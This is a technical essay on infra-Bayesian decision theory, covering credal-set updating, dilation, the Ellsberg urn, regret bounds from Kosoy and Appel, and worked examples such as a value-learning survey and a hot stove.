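Kosoy's fuzzy sets give general infradistributions a meaning, but Shah wanted something in the world to determine which infradistribution the agent should have. He worried that the agent was choosing a belief to justify its behavior, when its behavior should follow from the facts. He and Kosoy agreed about the mathematics, and he proposed setting the philosophy aside for a while.

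In economics, Klibanoff and colleagues point out a similar problem with maximin itself. The set of distributions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem reflects both what a person believes and how much they dislike ignorance, so someone with a larger set may know less or may be more cautious. If the set represents only the person's information, this ambiguity disappears, but then everyone who uses maximin has the same extreme attitude to ignorance. The smooth rule avoids this by representing the attitude separately with φ, but it needs μ to do so.

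The converted Hurwicz rule shows what can go wrong when one belief has to serve both purposes. With t = 0.5, every distribution in the agent's new credal set gives the feature at least an even chance of turning out well, so the guaranteed value of the risky option is 5.5. But no evidence supports that lower bound on the chance. If the feature always turns out badly, the agent gets 1 every time.

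## Does a worst-case agent see any point in gathering information?

A Bayesian learns by shifting probability toward the hypotheses that best predicted what it saw. An agent with a credal set has no probabilities to shift among the distributions in the set, because it has left open which one is right. It could apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then take the minimum as before, but this ignores how well each one predicted the evidence. Updating this way can also lead the agent to abandon its own plans, or even to give up reward to avoid information.

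### A discredited belief takes over

Shah's 2021 summary for the Alignment Newsletter illustrates the problem with an agent that doesn't know which of two beliefs, A and B, is right. The agent then sees evidence that had a probability of 50% under A and only 1% under B. A should now count for more, but scaling each belief's values by the probability it gave the evidence, which seems the natural adjustment, has the opposite effect. It makes all of B's values tiny, so the minimum comes from B and the agent bases its decision on the belief that predicted the evidence worse.

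Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses between a bold action and a careful one after seeing the evidence. The bold action is worth 0.9 under belief A and 0.4 under belief B, while the careful one is worth 0.5 under both. If the evidence had been different, the agent would have expected a utility of 0.6 under either belief.

| Method | Bold: A, B | Careful: A, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
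| Update each belief separately | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | Careful |
| Scale by the probability of the evidence | 0.45, 0.004 | 0.25, 0.005 | Careful |
| Scale, then add the value expected under other evidence | 0.75, 0.598 | 0.55, 0.599 | Bold |

The last row shows the infra-Bayesian method. Under B, nearly all of the agent's expected utility came from cases where it would have seen something else. Scaling alone discards that utility, which makes B look far worse than it did at the start. Adding it back restores the comparison the agent would have made in advance.

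To keep track of this, the theory replaces each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a distribution whose total may be less than 1, and b is a fixed amount of utility. When the agent observes an event L, the update is

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the utility m assigned to histories outside L)

The agent then rescales everything so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect its ranking of actions. If the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, and their agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent. Their program stores only the corners of each set, because the update never creates new ones.

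The rule makes the agent dynamically consistent. If two plans differ only in what they do after a particular observation, the one that looks better after that observation also looked at least as good beforehand. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from its original plan.

But the rule doesn't always reduce B's influence. If B's payoff under other evidence had been only 0.2, the bold action's total under B would be 0.202 and the careful one's 0.203. The agent would then choose the careful action, giving up 0.4 under A to gain 0.1 under a belief that made the observed evidence very unlikely. B was the worst case before the evidence came in, and it still is. If A and B were separate hypotheses with equal prior weight, the bold action would win by 0.476 to about 0.377. So evidence reduces a hypothesis's influence in the usual way only when the hypothesis has its own weight in the prior.

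### Heads, tails and an earlier self

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 introduction explains the update with a coin. The agent sees the result of a fair toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the REVERSE HEADS environment, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent treats both environments as possible.

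| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so updating them separately changes nothing. Saying either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer sees any reason to prefer "tails".

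The infra-Bayesian agent remembers what its plan would have earned on tails, weighted by the probability of tails: 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now brings the totals to 1 and 0.25, and saying "tails" brings them to 0.5 and 0.75. "Tails" has the better minimum, 0.5 against 0.25, as it did before the toss.

The introduction considers only plans without randomization. If the agent could use a private random number, its best plan would be to say "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads, which guarantees 0.625. After separate updating, it would say "heads" half the time, which guarantees only 0.5. Randomizing breaks the tie, but the agent still prefers a different plan after updating than it did before.

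One reader of the introduction didn't see why the agent should follow the preference it had before the coin flip. The reader changed the payoff for saying "heads" after heads in REVERSE HEADS to 0.1. Once the coin has landed heads, "heads" earns at least 0.1, while "tails" might earn nothing. Before the flip, however, a plan to match the coin still guarantees only 0.3, so the infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails".

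One of the theory's developers answered that Bayesians face the same question: if priors are subjective, why should later beliefs follow from them by Bayes' rule? Each update describes what an agent would do if its earlier self could enforce its opinions. Learning guarantees are also stated from the viewpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them ought to stay consistent with the prior. The developer acknowledged that an earlier self might have good reason to defer to a later one that reasons better, for example because it has finished some long computations.

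The comparison with Bayes only partly holds. A Bayesian's earlier and later selves agree even though the later one ignores everything that can no longer happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian's agree only because the later one still counts 0.5 or 0.25 for a toss of tails that didn't occur. The reader's complaint seems reasonable for a single round, because "heads" is now the safer word. But over 1,000 rounds in which the environment can change each time, always saying "tails" gives an expected total of at least 500, while the reader's plan could give as little as 300.

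Another reader doubted that a limited agent needs full dynamic consistency. The reader argued that people don't have it, and that an agent that fundamentally revises its model of the world may never return to a situation where someone could exploit the change. One proponent of the theory questioned the need to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but conceded that practical algorithms might use a simpler update. Another proponent was more receptive, and said that people were already looking for ways to relax dynamic consistency and that finding one would be extremely interesting.

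### When every answer makes things vaguer

Statisticians had found a stranger problem with updating each distribution separately. Suppose a fair coin determines one bit, and a second, independent bit is 1 with an unknown probability r between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent initially gives the first bit a probability of exactly 0.5 of being 1, then learns only whether the two bits match. That probability becomes r if they match and 1 − r if they differ, so either answer widens a precise 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

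This is called dilation. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman investigated when it occurs. In a later review, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), they point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

For example, suppose the agent is offered a bet that gains 1.1 if the first bit is 1 and loses 1 if it is 0. Before the agent hears an answer, the bet has an expected gain of 0.05. After either answer, the lowest expected gain is 0.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.79, so an agent that updates separately refuses the bet. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.05 not to hear the answer.

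The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole plans:

| Plan | Expected gain if r = 0.1 | Expected gain if r = 0.9 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bet only if the bits are the same | −0.395 | 0.445 | −0.395 |
| Bet only if they differ | 0.445 | −0.395 | −0.395 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the bet whatever it hears. A low r makes the bet bad when the bits are the same but good when they differ, and the recorded utility preserves that balance. The probabilities still dilate, but this no longer changes what the agent does. If someone offered the bet only when the bits were the same, the agent would sensibly refuse, since r might be 0.1.

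More generally, a free observation can't lower this agent's guaranteed value, as long as nothing in the world reacts to the agent looking. The agent can still choose any plan that ignores the observation, and it can rely on itself to carry that plan out.

### Paying not to know

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use such examples to attack the idea that aversion to unknown probabilities is rational. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The player bets on black or red for a prize of 10. In one version a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 10 whichever colour the player bet on.

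| Version | Guaranteed value of backing black | Guaranteed value of backing red |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays nothing | 3.33 | 0 |
| Yellow pays 10 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

A maximin agent bets on black in the first version and red in the second. Suppose that in the second version it learns, before choosing, that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each probability distribution separately, the chance of black now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of red from 0 to 2/3, so it switches to black. Its guaranteed expected payoff is 6.67 without the information but only 3.33 with it, so an agent that foresees the switch would pay up to 3.33 to avoid finding out.

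An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can do even worse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein let it choose between backing black with the yellow prize and paying a small fee to postpone the choice of colour. It pays the fee, intending to back red, but then backs black. The agent ends up poorer by the fee than if it had backed black from the start, whatever colour the ball is.

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) doesn't accept that avoiding information is just a sensible form of commitment. A smoker who flushes away cigarettes has an urge that argument can't remove, whereas a worst-case agent that avoids information is protecting itself from its own way of modeling the world, which it could change. In a reply, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) argues that such behavior reflects basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown.

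The urn example shows that an agent with these preferences can either keep to its plan or ignore payoffs that can no longer happen, but not both. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan, so it accepts the information and still bets on red. But it would bet on black if a yellow ball would have paid nothing instead of 10, even though it knows in both cases that the ball isn't yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein present this as a sunk-cost error. Suppose the yellow prize costs 3. Buying it and backing red guarantees 3.67, which beats 3.33, so the agent buys it. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, it backs red, though without the purchase it would have backed black. The switch comes from the yellow prize, which the agent now knows it won't get, rather than from the 3 it spent, since red would look just as good if the prize had been free. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't remove this oddity,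 because it works by counting such prizes.

They also criticize a rule by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff that discards whichever distributions would make the agent change its original plan. They argue that beliefs should change only in response to facts. The infra-Bayesian rule discards no distributions, but the utility it records depends on what the agent wants, so the same criticism applies. One of the developers of infra-Bayesianism has noted that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update in 1993.

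*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) defends the opposite choice. Its decision maker keeps only the distributions that the evidence leaves sufficiently plausible and applies Bayes' rule to those. In Shah's example, such an agent could drop B and take the bold action, however bad the outcome under B. The agent will sometimes reverse its plans because it has learned which distributions to trust, and a person might well endorse those reversals.

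### Evidence that changes nothing

An agent that never avoids information may still have no use for it. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a bandit where one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities afresh at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It would keep doing so however often the first arm paid more, because the mechanism might lower that arm's probability once the agent switched. Aryal and colleagues consider this behavior correct, and it is correct if the probabilities can change in this way. A designer who expected them to be stable would need to include that as a hypothesis.

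In another of their experiments, the agent learns which of two arms pays more often and then avoids it. In risky worlds, that arm occasionally causes a catastrophic loss. The agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. It judges each arm by its worst case across safe and risky worlds, so no run of good results could change its choice. When 99% of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with an accurate prior.

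### Learning what people want

A newcomer to infra-Bayesianism raised this problem for an AI system meant to learn human values. If the system is unsure what people want and assumes the worst, would it do research to narrow the possibilities? Or would it expect the worst of the remaining possibilities to be true anyway, so that research could lower the best case but never raise the worst?

Suppose the system has to decide whether to dam a river. One hypothesis is that people mainly want the river left alone, and the other is that they mainly want the electricity. Each has a prior weight of 0.5 and is incomplete because it doesn't specify future rainfall. The table gives the lowest value over all patterns of rainfall.

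| Action | People prefer the river | People prefer electricity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Leave the river | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Without more information, the system leaves the river alone. Now suppose it can run a survey that identifies people's preference with a probability of at least a under either hypothesis. If it does whatever the survey recommends, its lowest value is 0.1 + 0.6a if people prefer the river and 0.3 + 0.5a if they prefer electricity. The score is the average of these, so the survey is worth

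(0.2 + 0.55a) − 0.50 = 0.55a − 0.30

when this is positive, and nothing otherwise. With a guaranteed accuracy of 90%, the survey raises the score from 0.50 to 0.695, so the system would give up as much as 0.195 to run it. Research can therefore raise the worst case, because the system chooses its action after seeing the result.

The advantage of the 90% survey doesn't depend on the weights. If the system took a single minimum over both preferences, choosing at random in the best proportions would guarantee about 0.48, while using the survey would guarantee 0.64.

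The survey is worthless to the infra-Bayesian system if its guaranteed accuracy is below about 55%. If the hypotheses don't connect the survey to what people want, the system can count on only 50% accuracy, so it wouldn't run the survey, as the newcomer feared. A Bayesian who thought every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely would treat the survey as 75% accurate and value it at about 0.11. The infra-Bayesian system would therefore learn about human values only through channels that its hypotheses guarantee are at least somewhat reliable, and it would undervalue many others.

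Someone who replied to the newcomer had a different worry, that a utility function that works with worst-case reasoning might look bizarre to the people who are supposed to check it, because the utility function that makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent decides. The newcomer thought that a system that had learned people's preferences over gambles as well as outcomes would have a utility function that people could recognize.

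That would be true if the system correctly modeled how people choose. But suppose it sees someone take a gamble that pays 10 or 1, at unknown odds, instead of a guaranteed 2. If it assumes that people also treat any odds as possible and plan for the worst, it has to conclude that this person likes getting 1 at least as much as getting 2. More observations of the same kind would make it more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

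## Do richer sets of hypotheses cure the pessimism?

Most defences of the infra-Bayesian agent so far have given it another, narrower hypothesis. The agent goes to work if it has a hypothesis that limits the risk of a stroke, and it bets on the odd bits if it has one that predicts them. Adding hypotheses is also the main remedy the theory's developers propose. For this to work, at least one of the extra hypotheses has to be both true and useful, and the agent has to find this out without losing too much.

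### Why a refinement never guarantees less

Suppose hypothesis B refines hypothesis A, meaning that every distribution in B's credal set is also in A's. For any fixed policy, the lowest expected utility over B's set is at least as high as the lowest over A's, because removing distributions can't lower the minimum. The policy that is best for A therefore guarantees at least as much under B, and some other policy may guarantee more.

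For even-odds bets of 1 on an odd bit, a series of refinements might look like this:

| Chance that the bit is 1 | Best choice | Guaranteed gain per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.70 | Decline | 0 |
| 0.48 to 0.66 | Decline | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | Bet on 1 | 0.10 |
| Exactly 0.60 | Bet on 1 | 0.20 |

The first refinement does not help because the interval still includes 0.5. The last one removes all remaining ambiguity, so the maximin agent acts just like a Bayesian.

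If the real chance is 0.46, though, only the first hypothesis in the table is true, and an agent that relied on the third would lose 0.08 per bet on average. The agent therefore keeps both the loose hypothesis and the narrow one and has to learn which it can rely on.

### What the agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a precise version of this kind of learning. An agent makes T decisions in a row. Each hypothesis M assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action, and V(M) is the hypothesis's guaranteed value per round. The regret of a policy π against M is

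REG(π, M, T) = max over environments θ that satisfy M of [ T · V(M) − expected total reward of π in θ ]

An environment satisfies M if, whatever has happened before, it draws each outcome from a distribution that M allows for the agent's action. Which allowed distribution it uses can depend on everything the agent has done.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy π for each T such that, for every hypothesis M in the class, the average regret REG(π, M, T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. The policy can't depend on which hypothesis is true. So for any M and any ε > 0, once T is large enough, the agent averages at least V(M) − ε per round in every environment that satisfies M. Appel and Kosoy use a stricter definition, in which the largest regret over the class must grow no faster than T^p for some p below 1.

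The guarantee applies to every true hypothesis at once, so the agent secures nearly the value of the best true hypothesis on its list, even if looser ones are also true. This is the strongest formal reply to the charge of pessimism. But the guarantee sets only a lower limit on value, and it leaves open much of what the agent does when things go better than that.

The agent also needs time to explore. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, describes a bird that gets seeds by stepping on one of three levers. A famished bird cares mostly about the next few seeds, so it may settle on the first lever that looks good and never discover a better one. Gelb therefore judges a family of policies, one for each discount factor, by how they perform as the factor approaches 1 and the future counts for almost as much as the present. The losses from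 early experiments then become negligible, provided none of them is a trap.

An agent that maximizes the weighted score over its hypotheses will learn any learnable class in which every hypothesis has a positive weight. The policy with the highest weighted score also has the lowest weighted average regret. Since regret is never negative, a low average keeps the regret on each hypothesis low. For example, if the weighted average is below 0.0001 a round, the regret on a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 is below 0.01 a round.

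### A hundred bets on the odd bits

In the exchange with Shah, one of the developers suggested that the agent could occasionally bet on the odd bits and stop if it kept losing. Suppose there are 10,000 odd bits and the agent has two hypotheses. The loose one puts the chance of a 1 between 0.45 and 0.70, and the narrow one puts it between 0.55 and 0.65.

A trial of 100 bets on 1 has an expected loss of at most 10. If the narrow hypothesis is true, the next 9,900 bets have an expected gain of at least 990. But the agent has to decide after the trial whether to continue, and 100 bets aren't much evidence. Suppose it continues only if more than half of the bits were 1. It will then continue by mistake about 13% of the time if the chance of a 1 is 0.45, and give up by mistake about 18% of the time if the chance is 0.55.

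The loose hypothesis also lets Murphy set the chance of winning at 0.55 during the trial and 0.45 from then on. An agent that treats a successful trial as proof that the bets are favorable would then lose an average of 990 on the remaining bets. A better plan is to keep betting but stop for good if the running total ever falls to −30.

| Plan | Expected total if the chance is always 0.45 | If it is 0.55 for 100 bits, then 0.45 | If it is always 0.55 |
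|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 100 times, then continue only if ahead | −143 | −799 | 819 |
| Bet until 30 behind | −30 | −30 | 998 |

The last plan can't lose more than 30, whatever Murphy does. If Murphy lets the agent get 500 ahead and then starts making it lose, the agent may lose the 500 and another 30, but then it stops. But bad luck could also make the agent stop when the narrow hypothesis is true. If the chance of a 1 never falls below 0.55, the probability that the agent ever falls 30 behind is at most (0.45/0.55)^30, or about 0.24%.

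If the narrow hypothesis has weight w and the loose one has the rest, this plan scores at least 998w − 30(1 − w), which beats never betting whenever w is above about 3%. Over a million bits, the agent could set its limit at 60, and the narrow hypothesis would need a weight of only about 0.06%. The limit only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of bits, so the worst possible loss per bit shrinks toward zero. With only 100 bits, the agent would risk almost as much as it could gain, so it would need to give the narrow hypothesis far more weight.

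### Two kinds of coin

A refinement doesn't help an agent that can't learn it. The developer who answered the chess reader illustrated this with two games in which an agent predicts coin tosses. In the first, Murphy picks a coin of unknown bias at the start and has to keep it. In the second, he can change the bias before every toss. Past tosses are evidence about future ones only in the first game.

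Suppose the scoring is the same as in the 100-bit guessing game. In the first game, the agent has one hypothesis for each possible bias of the coin. If the chance of heads is p, a player who knows p expects to score d = |2p − 1| per toss. An agent that doesn't know p can guess whichever side has come up more often so far and pass when there is a tie. However long the game lasts, its expected total is at most 1/d below the informed player's. That is at most about 1.7 points for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time (d = 0.6) and 50 points for one that lands heads 51% of the time (d = 0.02).

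A nearly fair coin takes longer to identify, but each mistake about it matters less. The agent falls short by at most 2d on each toss, so its total shortfall over T tosses is at most the smaller of 1/d and 2dT, which never exceeds √(2T), whatever the bias. Over 10,000 tosses, the limit is about 141 points, or 0.014 per toss. Bounds that grow with the square root of T are common in this field.

Suppose the agent in the second game has a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of results. Each hypothesis guarantees a perfect score of 1 per toss, so no hypothesis could guarantee more. But for any policy, there is a sequence in which each toss lands on the side the agent is less likely to guess, making its expected score zero or less. Its average regret against that sequence's hypothesis never falls below 1, so the class isn't learnable.

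The agent could instead have a single hypothesis that the bias may change at every toss. A class containing only this hypothesis is learnable, because an agent that always passes has no regret, but the guaranteed value is zero. Splitting a loose hypothesis into narrower ones therefore helps only if the agent can learn from experience which ones to rely on.

### Learning with a few actions

Learning is fairly easy if the agent has only a few actions and each hypothesis assigns each action a credal set that stays the same in every round. The agent usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others from time to time, though less and less often. If a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least c for an action, the observed average for that action can't stay far below c.

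Murphy can lure the agent to another action by keeping that action's rewards high for a while. When he lowers them, the action's average falls, and the agent abandons the action once its average drops below that of the guaranteed action. In the long run, the agent's overall average is therefore no lower than about c. This works for intervals like the ones for the odd bits.

Learning theorists already had algorithms for adversarial bandits that achieve a regret of order √(KT) with K actions over T rounds. For the three choices in the odd-bit example and 10,000 bits, √(KT) is about 173. But this bound is useless for some problems, which have millions of possible actions or infinitely many.

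### Learning when there are many actions

Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which she posted in May 2024 as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits", gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of actions. The bound relies instead on assumptions about how the hypotheses are related.

One of her examples is a city with two roads from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road that crosses both. Every day, an algorithm chooses how long the lights stay red and green at the two crossings, and then observes the traffic. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, and a fixed average number of drivers use the third road, but the algorithm doesn't know either number. How residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights. A hypothesis specifies the two averages and leaves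 this division open.

Kosoy's algorithm starts with all possible pairs of averages. It picks the pair with the highest guaranteed value and uses the best light settings for that pair until the observed traffic can rule out many of the remaining pairs. Then it discards the pairs that don't fit and repeats the process. If the traffic fits the chosen pair, the city gets roughly the value that the pair guarantees. If it doesn't, the algorithm gains evidence for ruling out pairs. This agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic when it chooses which hypothesis to try.

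Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after T rounds is at most

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T)

Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, and W is the number of independent linear conditions that each hypothesis puts on the average outcome. R is similar to a condition number, which measures how much a calculation magnifies small errors. The parameter s is a generalized sine of the angle at which the averages that satisfy a hypothesis's conditions meet the boundary of the possible averages. When the angle is shallow, s is close to 0 and the bound is large, because a small error in the conditions can greatly change the worst case.

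Kosoy also proves that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T in some problems. For this to happen, whenever a hypothesis would lead the agent to take a bad action, its predictions for that action must differ clearly from everything the true hypothesis allows. This condition fails if the misleading hypothesis is a refinement of the true one, because Murphy can then behave exactly as the misleading hypothesis predicts.

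Kosoy's main theorem doesn't cover the interval from 0.55 to 0.65. Its hypotheses must consist of equations, and an equation about a single bit either fixes the chance of a 1 exactly or leaves it open. Kosoy made this assumption to simplify the proof, but she also reports that regret bounds are often poor for hypotheses that only set a limit on the expected reward. The odd-bit example avoids this problem because it has only three choices.

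### What the newer bounds promise

Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for these problems in 2025 by replacing Z² with Z. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs each month for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. The chance of A depends on the doses and one unknown number. The chance of C depends on the doses and four unknown numbers, one for each combination of A and B. Nobody can predict B, so the hypotheses leave it unspecified.

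In Kosoy's representation, Z is 10, W is 5, s is 1 and R is at most 12. If the reward each month lies between 0 and 1, the doctor can't lose more than T in T months, so a bound is informative only when it is below T. Even without constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound is above T for the first 29 million months. The 2025 bound becomes informative after about 288,000 months, or 24,000 years. Bounds like these are usually very loose, and the algorithms may learn much faster, but these theorems don't guarantee this.

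The 2025 paper also covers agents that make several decisions in each round. A round is an episode of L steps in an environment with n states and A actions, and the environment resets after each episode. A hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for the next state and reward. Appel and Kosoy measure regret here against the guaranteed value, a less ambitious benchmark than the best action in hindsight. They had good reason to choose it, because earlier work had shown that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length.

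| Setting | Earlier bound | Bound from Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Many actions, hypotheses made of linear equations | Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T) | Z · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T) |
| Episodes of L steps | L² · ∛(n · A · T²) | L · √(n³ · A · T) |

The earlier bound for episodes has an extra factor of L because it allows a larger total reward in each episode. If we remove that factor to make the comparison fair, the new bound is better only when T is greater than n⁷ · A. With ten states and four actions, that is about 40 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The new bound is much better in the very long run, but an agent with fewer episodes might do just as well with the old one.

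### How more hypotheses slow learning down

Appel and Kosoy derive their bounds from a more general result, which holds for any closed convex credal sets, including intervals. They split learning into two tasks. The agent has to forecast the outcomes of its actions, and to choose actions that either earn a good reward or help it tell its hypotheses apart.

Their forecasting method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth. If a hypothesis is true but the market's forecasts keep contradicting it, its bettor makes a steady profit. The market sets its forecasts so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens, and no bettor's wealth can exceed that total. This limits how long the forecasts can keep contradicting a true hypothesis.

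Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. It is included because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but an agent that relied on that forecast would overvalue the action forever.

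The result for the whole agent is

REG ≤ 2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the forecasts, α limits the total overestimate of the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. D(ε), which Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, measures how far the agent might fall short of the values guaranteed by hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its forecast. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows only slowly, the first term grows roughly as the square root of T.

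For a list of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). With δ at 0.01, this is 7.6 for ten hypotheses and 19.1 for a million. If D(ε) is proportional to ε and doesn't otherwise change, going from ten hypotheses to a million makes the first term only about 60% larger, so forecasting isn't a serious obstacle to using a long list.

With many hypotheses, an agent can need many attempts to find a good action. Suppose a safe lever pays 0.5 every round, and there are 1,000 other levers. Under each of 1,000 hypotheses, a different one of these levers always pays 1, and the payoffs of the other 999 are unspecified. The agent has to try the levers one at a time, because in the worst case those 999 pay nothing. If one of the hypotheses is true and the agent tries the levers in random order, it will need about 500 attempts on average.

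Over 10,000 rounds, this search leaves the agent about 4,500 points better off than staying with the safe lever, but over 1,000 rounds it barely breaks even. If all the hypotheses are false, the agent can lose up to 500 points. Richer lists can therefore make an agent worse off if it doesn't have enough time to use what it learns.

### Can a computer do this?

The market has to update every bettor after every round, which is practical for a thousand hypotheses but not for every hypothesis an agent could write down. The agent also has to search for a good action, and in the episode setting each action is a complete policy. With ten states, ten steps and four choices at each step, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, policies that don't use randomness.

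Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they don't know whether an efficient one could match the √T growth of their bound for episodes. Kosoy and Pathak efficiently solved a version of robust bandits in 2026, but it covers a simpler kind of problem.

Kosoy's main argument against averaging over complete descriptions of the world was that an agent can only use averages it has the resources to compute. The same limit applies to a long list of incomplete hypotheses. An incomplete hypothesis can be much simpler than a complete description, but finding the best policy for thousands of them at once may still take more computing power than the agent has.

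### Which hypotheses are learnable?

When the chess reader raised the problem of overly loose hypotheses, the developer called learnability a big unstudied problem. Researchers now know much more about it. According to Appel and Kosoy, a class is learnable under their strict definition if D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough forecasting method exists. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the class isn't learnable in that sense.

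The upper and lower bounds on regret still leave a gap. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε, the upper bound over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), but the lower bound only as T^(1/2). An agent that runs for 100 million rounds might therefore have a regret anywhere from the order of 10,000 to the order of a million.

Their setting also assumes that every round or episode starts afresh, but in most real environments the effects of earlier decisions persist. Kosoy has proved that classes of incomplete hypotheses with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Nobody has a complete description of the learnable classes beyond such cases.

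### When the list misses the pattern

An agent with a long list of hypotheses can still be too pessimistic if none of them describes the regularity it needs. Suppose the list contains all 5,151 intervals with whole-percentage endpoints for the chance that a bit is 1, and each hypothesis applies the same interval to every bit. If the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are always 1, the only true hypothesis on the list is the interval from 0% to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Adding the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 would guarantee 50 points in the 100-bit guessing game.

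The useful regularity also has to be tight enough. The skeptic who constructed agents that waste reward on an unexpected sequence also tested the square-free example with incomplete hypotheses. Playing Y still loses the agent 1, and each 1 it observes now loses it another 10. The agent still plays Y as long as the 1s appear exactly in the square-free positions, which are about 60.8% of all positions. If they do, it loses an average of 7.08 a turn, 6.08 from the 1s and 1 from playing Y.

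Whether the learning guarantee rules out this habit depends on the agent's hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Largest average loss if the agent always plays X | Does the habit increase the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything may happen | 10.00 | No |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 7.50 | No |
| Every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0 | 6.67 | Yes, to at least 7.08 |

Under the first two hypotheses, Murphy does more damage by showing as many 1s as he can than by triggering the habit, so the habit doesn't add to the agent's regret. Under the third, he does more damage by triggering it. The agent's regret is then at least 0.41 a turn, so an agent that learns this hypothesis can't have the habit. All three hypotheses are true of the square-free sequence, but only the third describes it closely enough to rule out the habit.

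The skeptic sees this as the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning. An agent might need only a fairly short list of hypotheses if, for every environment it is likely to meet, the list includes one that is true and tight enough to prevent serious waste. Nobody has yet shown that such a list exists for the real world, or even stated precisely what it would have to contain.

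## What does the agent do when things go better than it assumed?

A worst-case guarantee is easy to meet when the worst doesn't happen. If an agent's best true hypothesis guarantees 50 points and good luck makes 80 available, the agent can waste 30 and still satisfy the learning guarantee. So a pessimistic standard can allow carelessness, even though people usually blame pessimism for excessive caution.

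David Matolcsi, the skeptic who tested the square-free example, studied the theory for several months with Kosoy as his mentor. He illustrates the complaint with a hot stove in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023).

### The hot stove

Matolcsi's agent has learned from many burns that the stove always hurts its hand, and it has no model of most other things. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, so everything it can't model is going badly, as it assumed. When the rain stops, things are better than the worst case, but the agent still avoids the stove because Murphy might give up a little rain to trick it into burning itself. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so Murphy would never have allowed both. The agent has no plan for this situation, so it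 may as well touch the stove.

Suppose a burn loses the agent 5, the sunshine is worth 3 and the coin is worth 4. After the sunshine, the agent is 3 above its guaranteed minimum, and a burn would leave it 2 below. After the coin, it is 7 above, and a burn would still leave it 2 above, even though the stove is just as hot as before.

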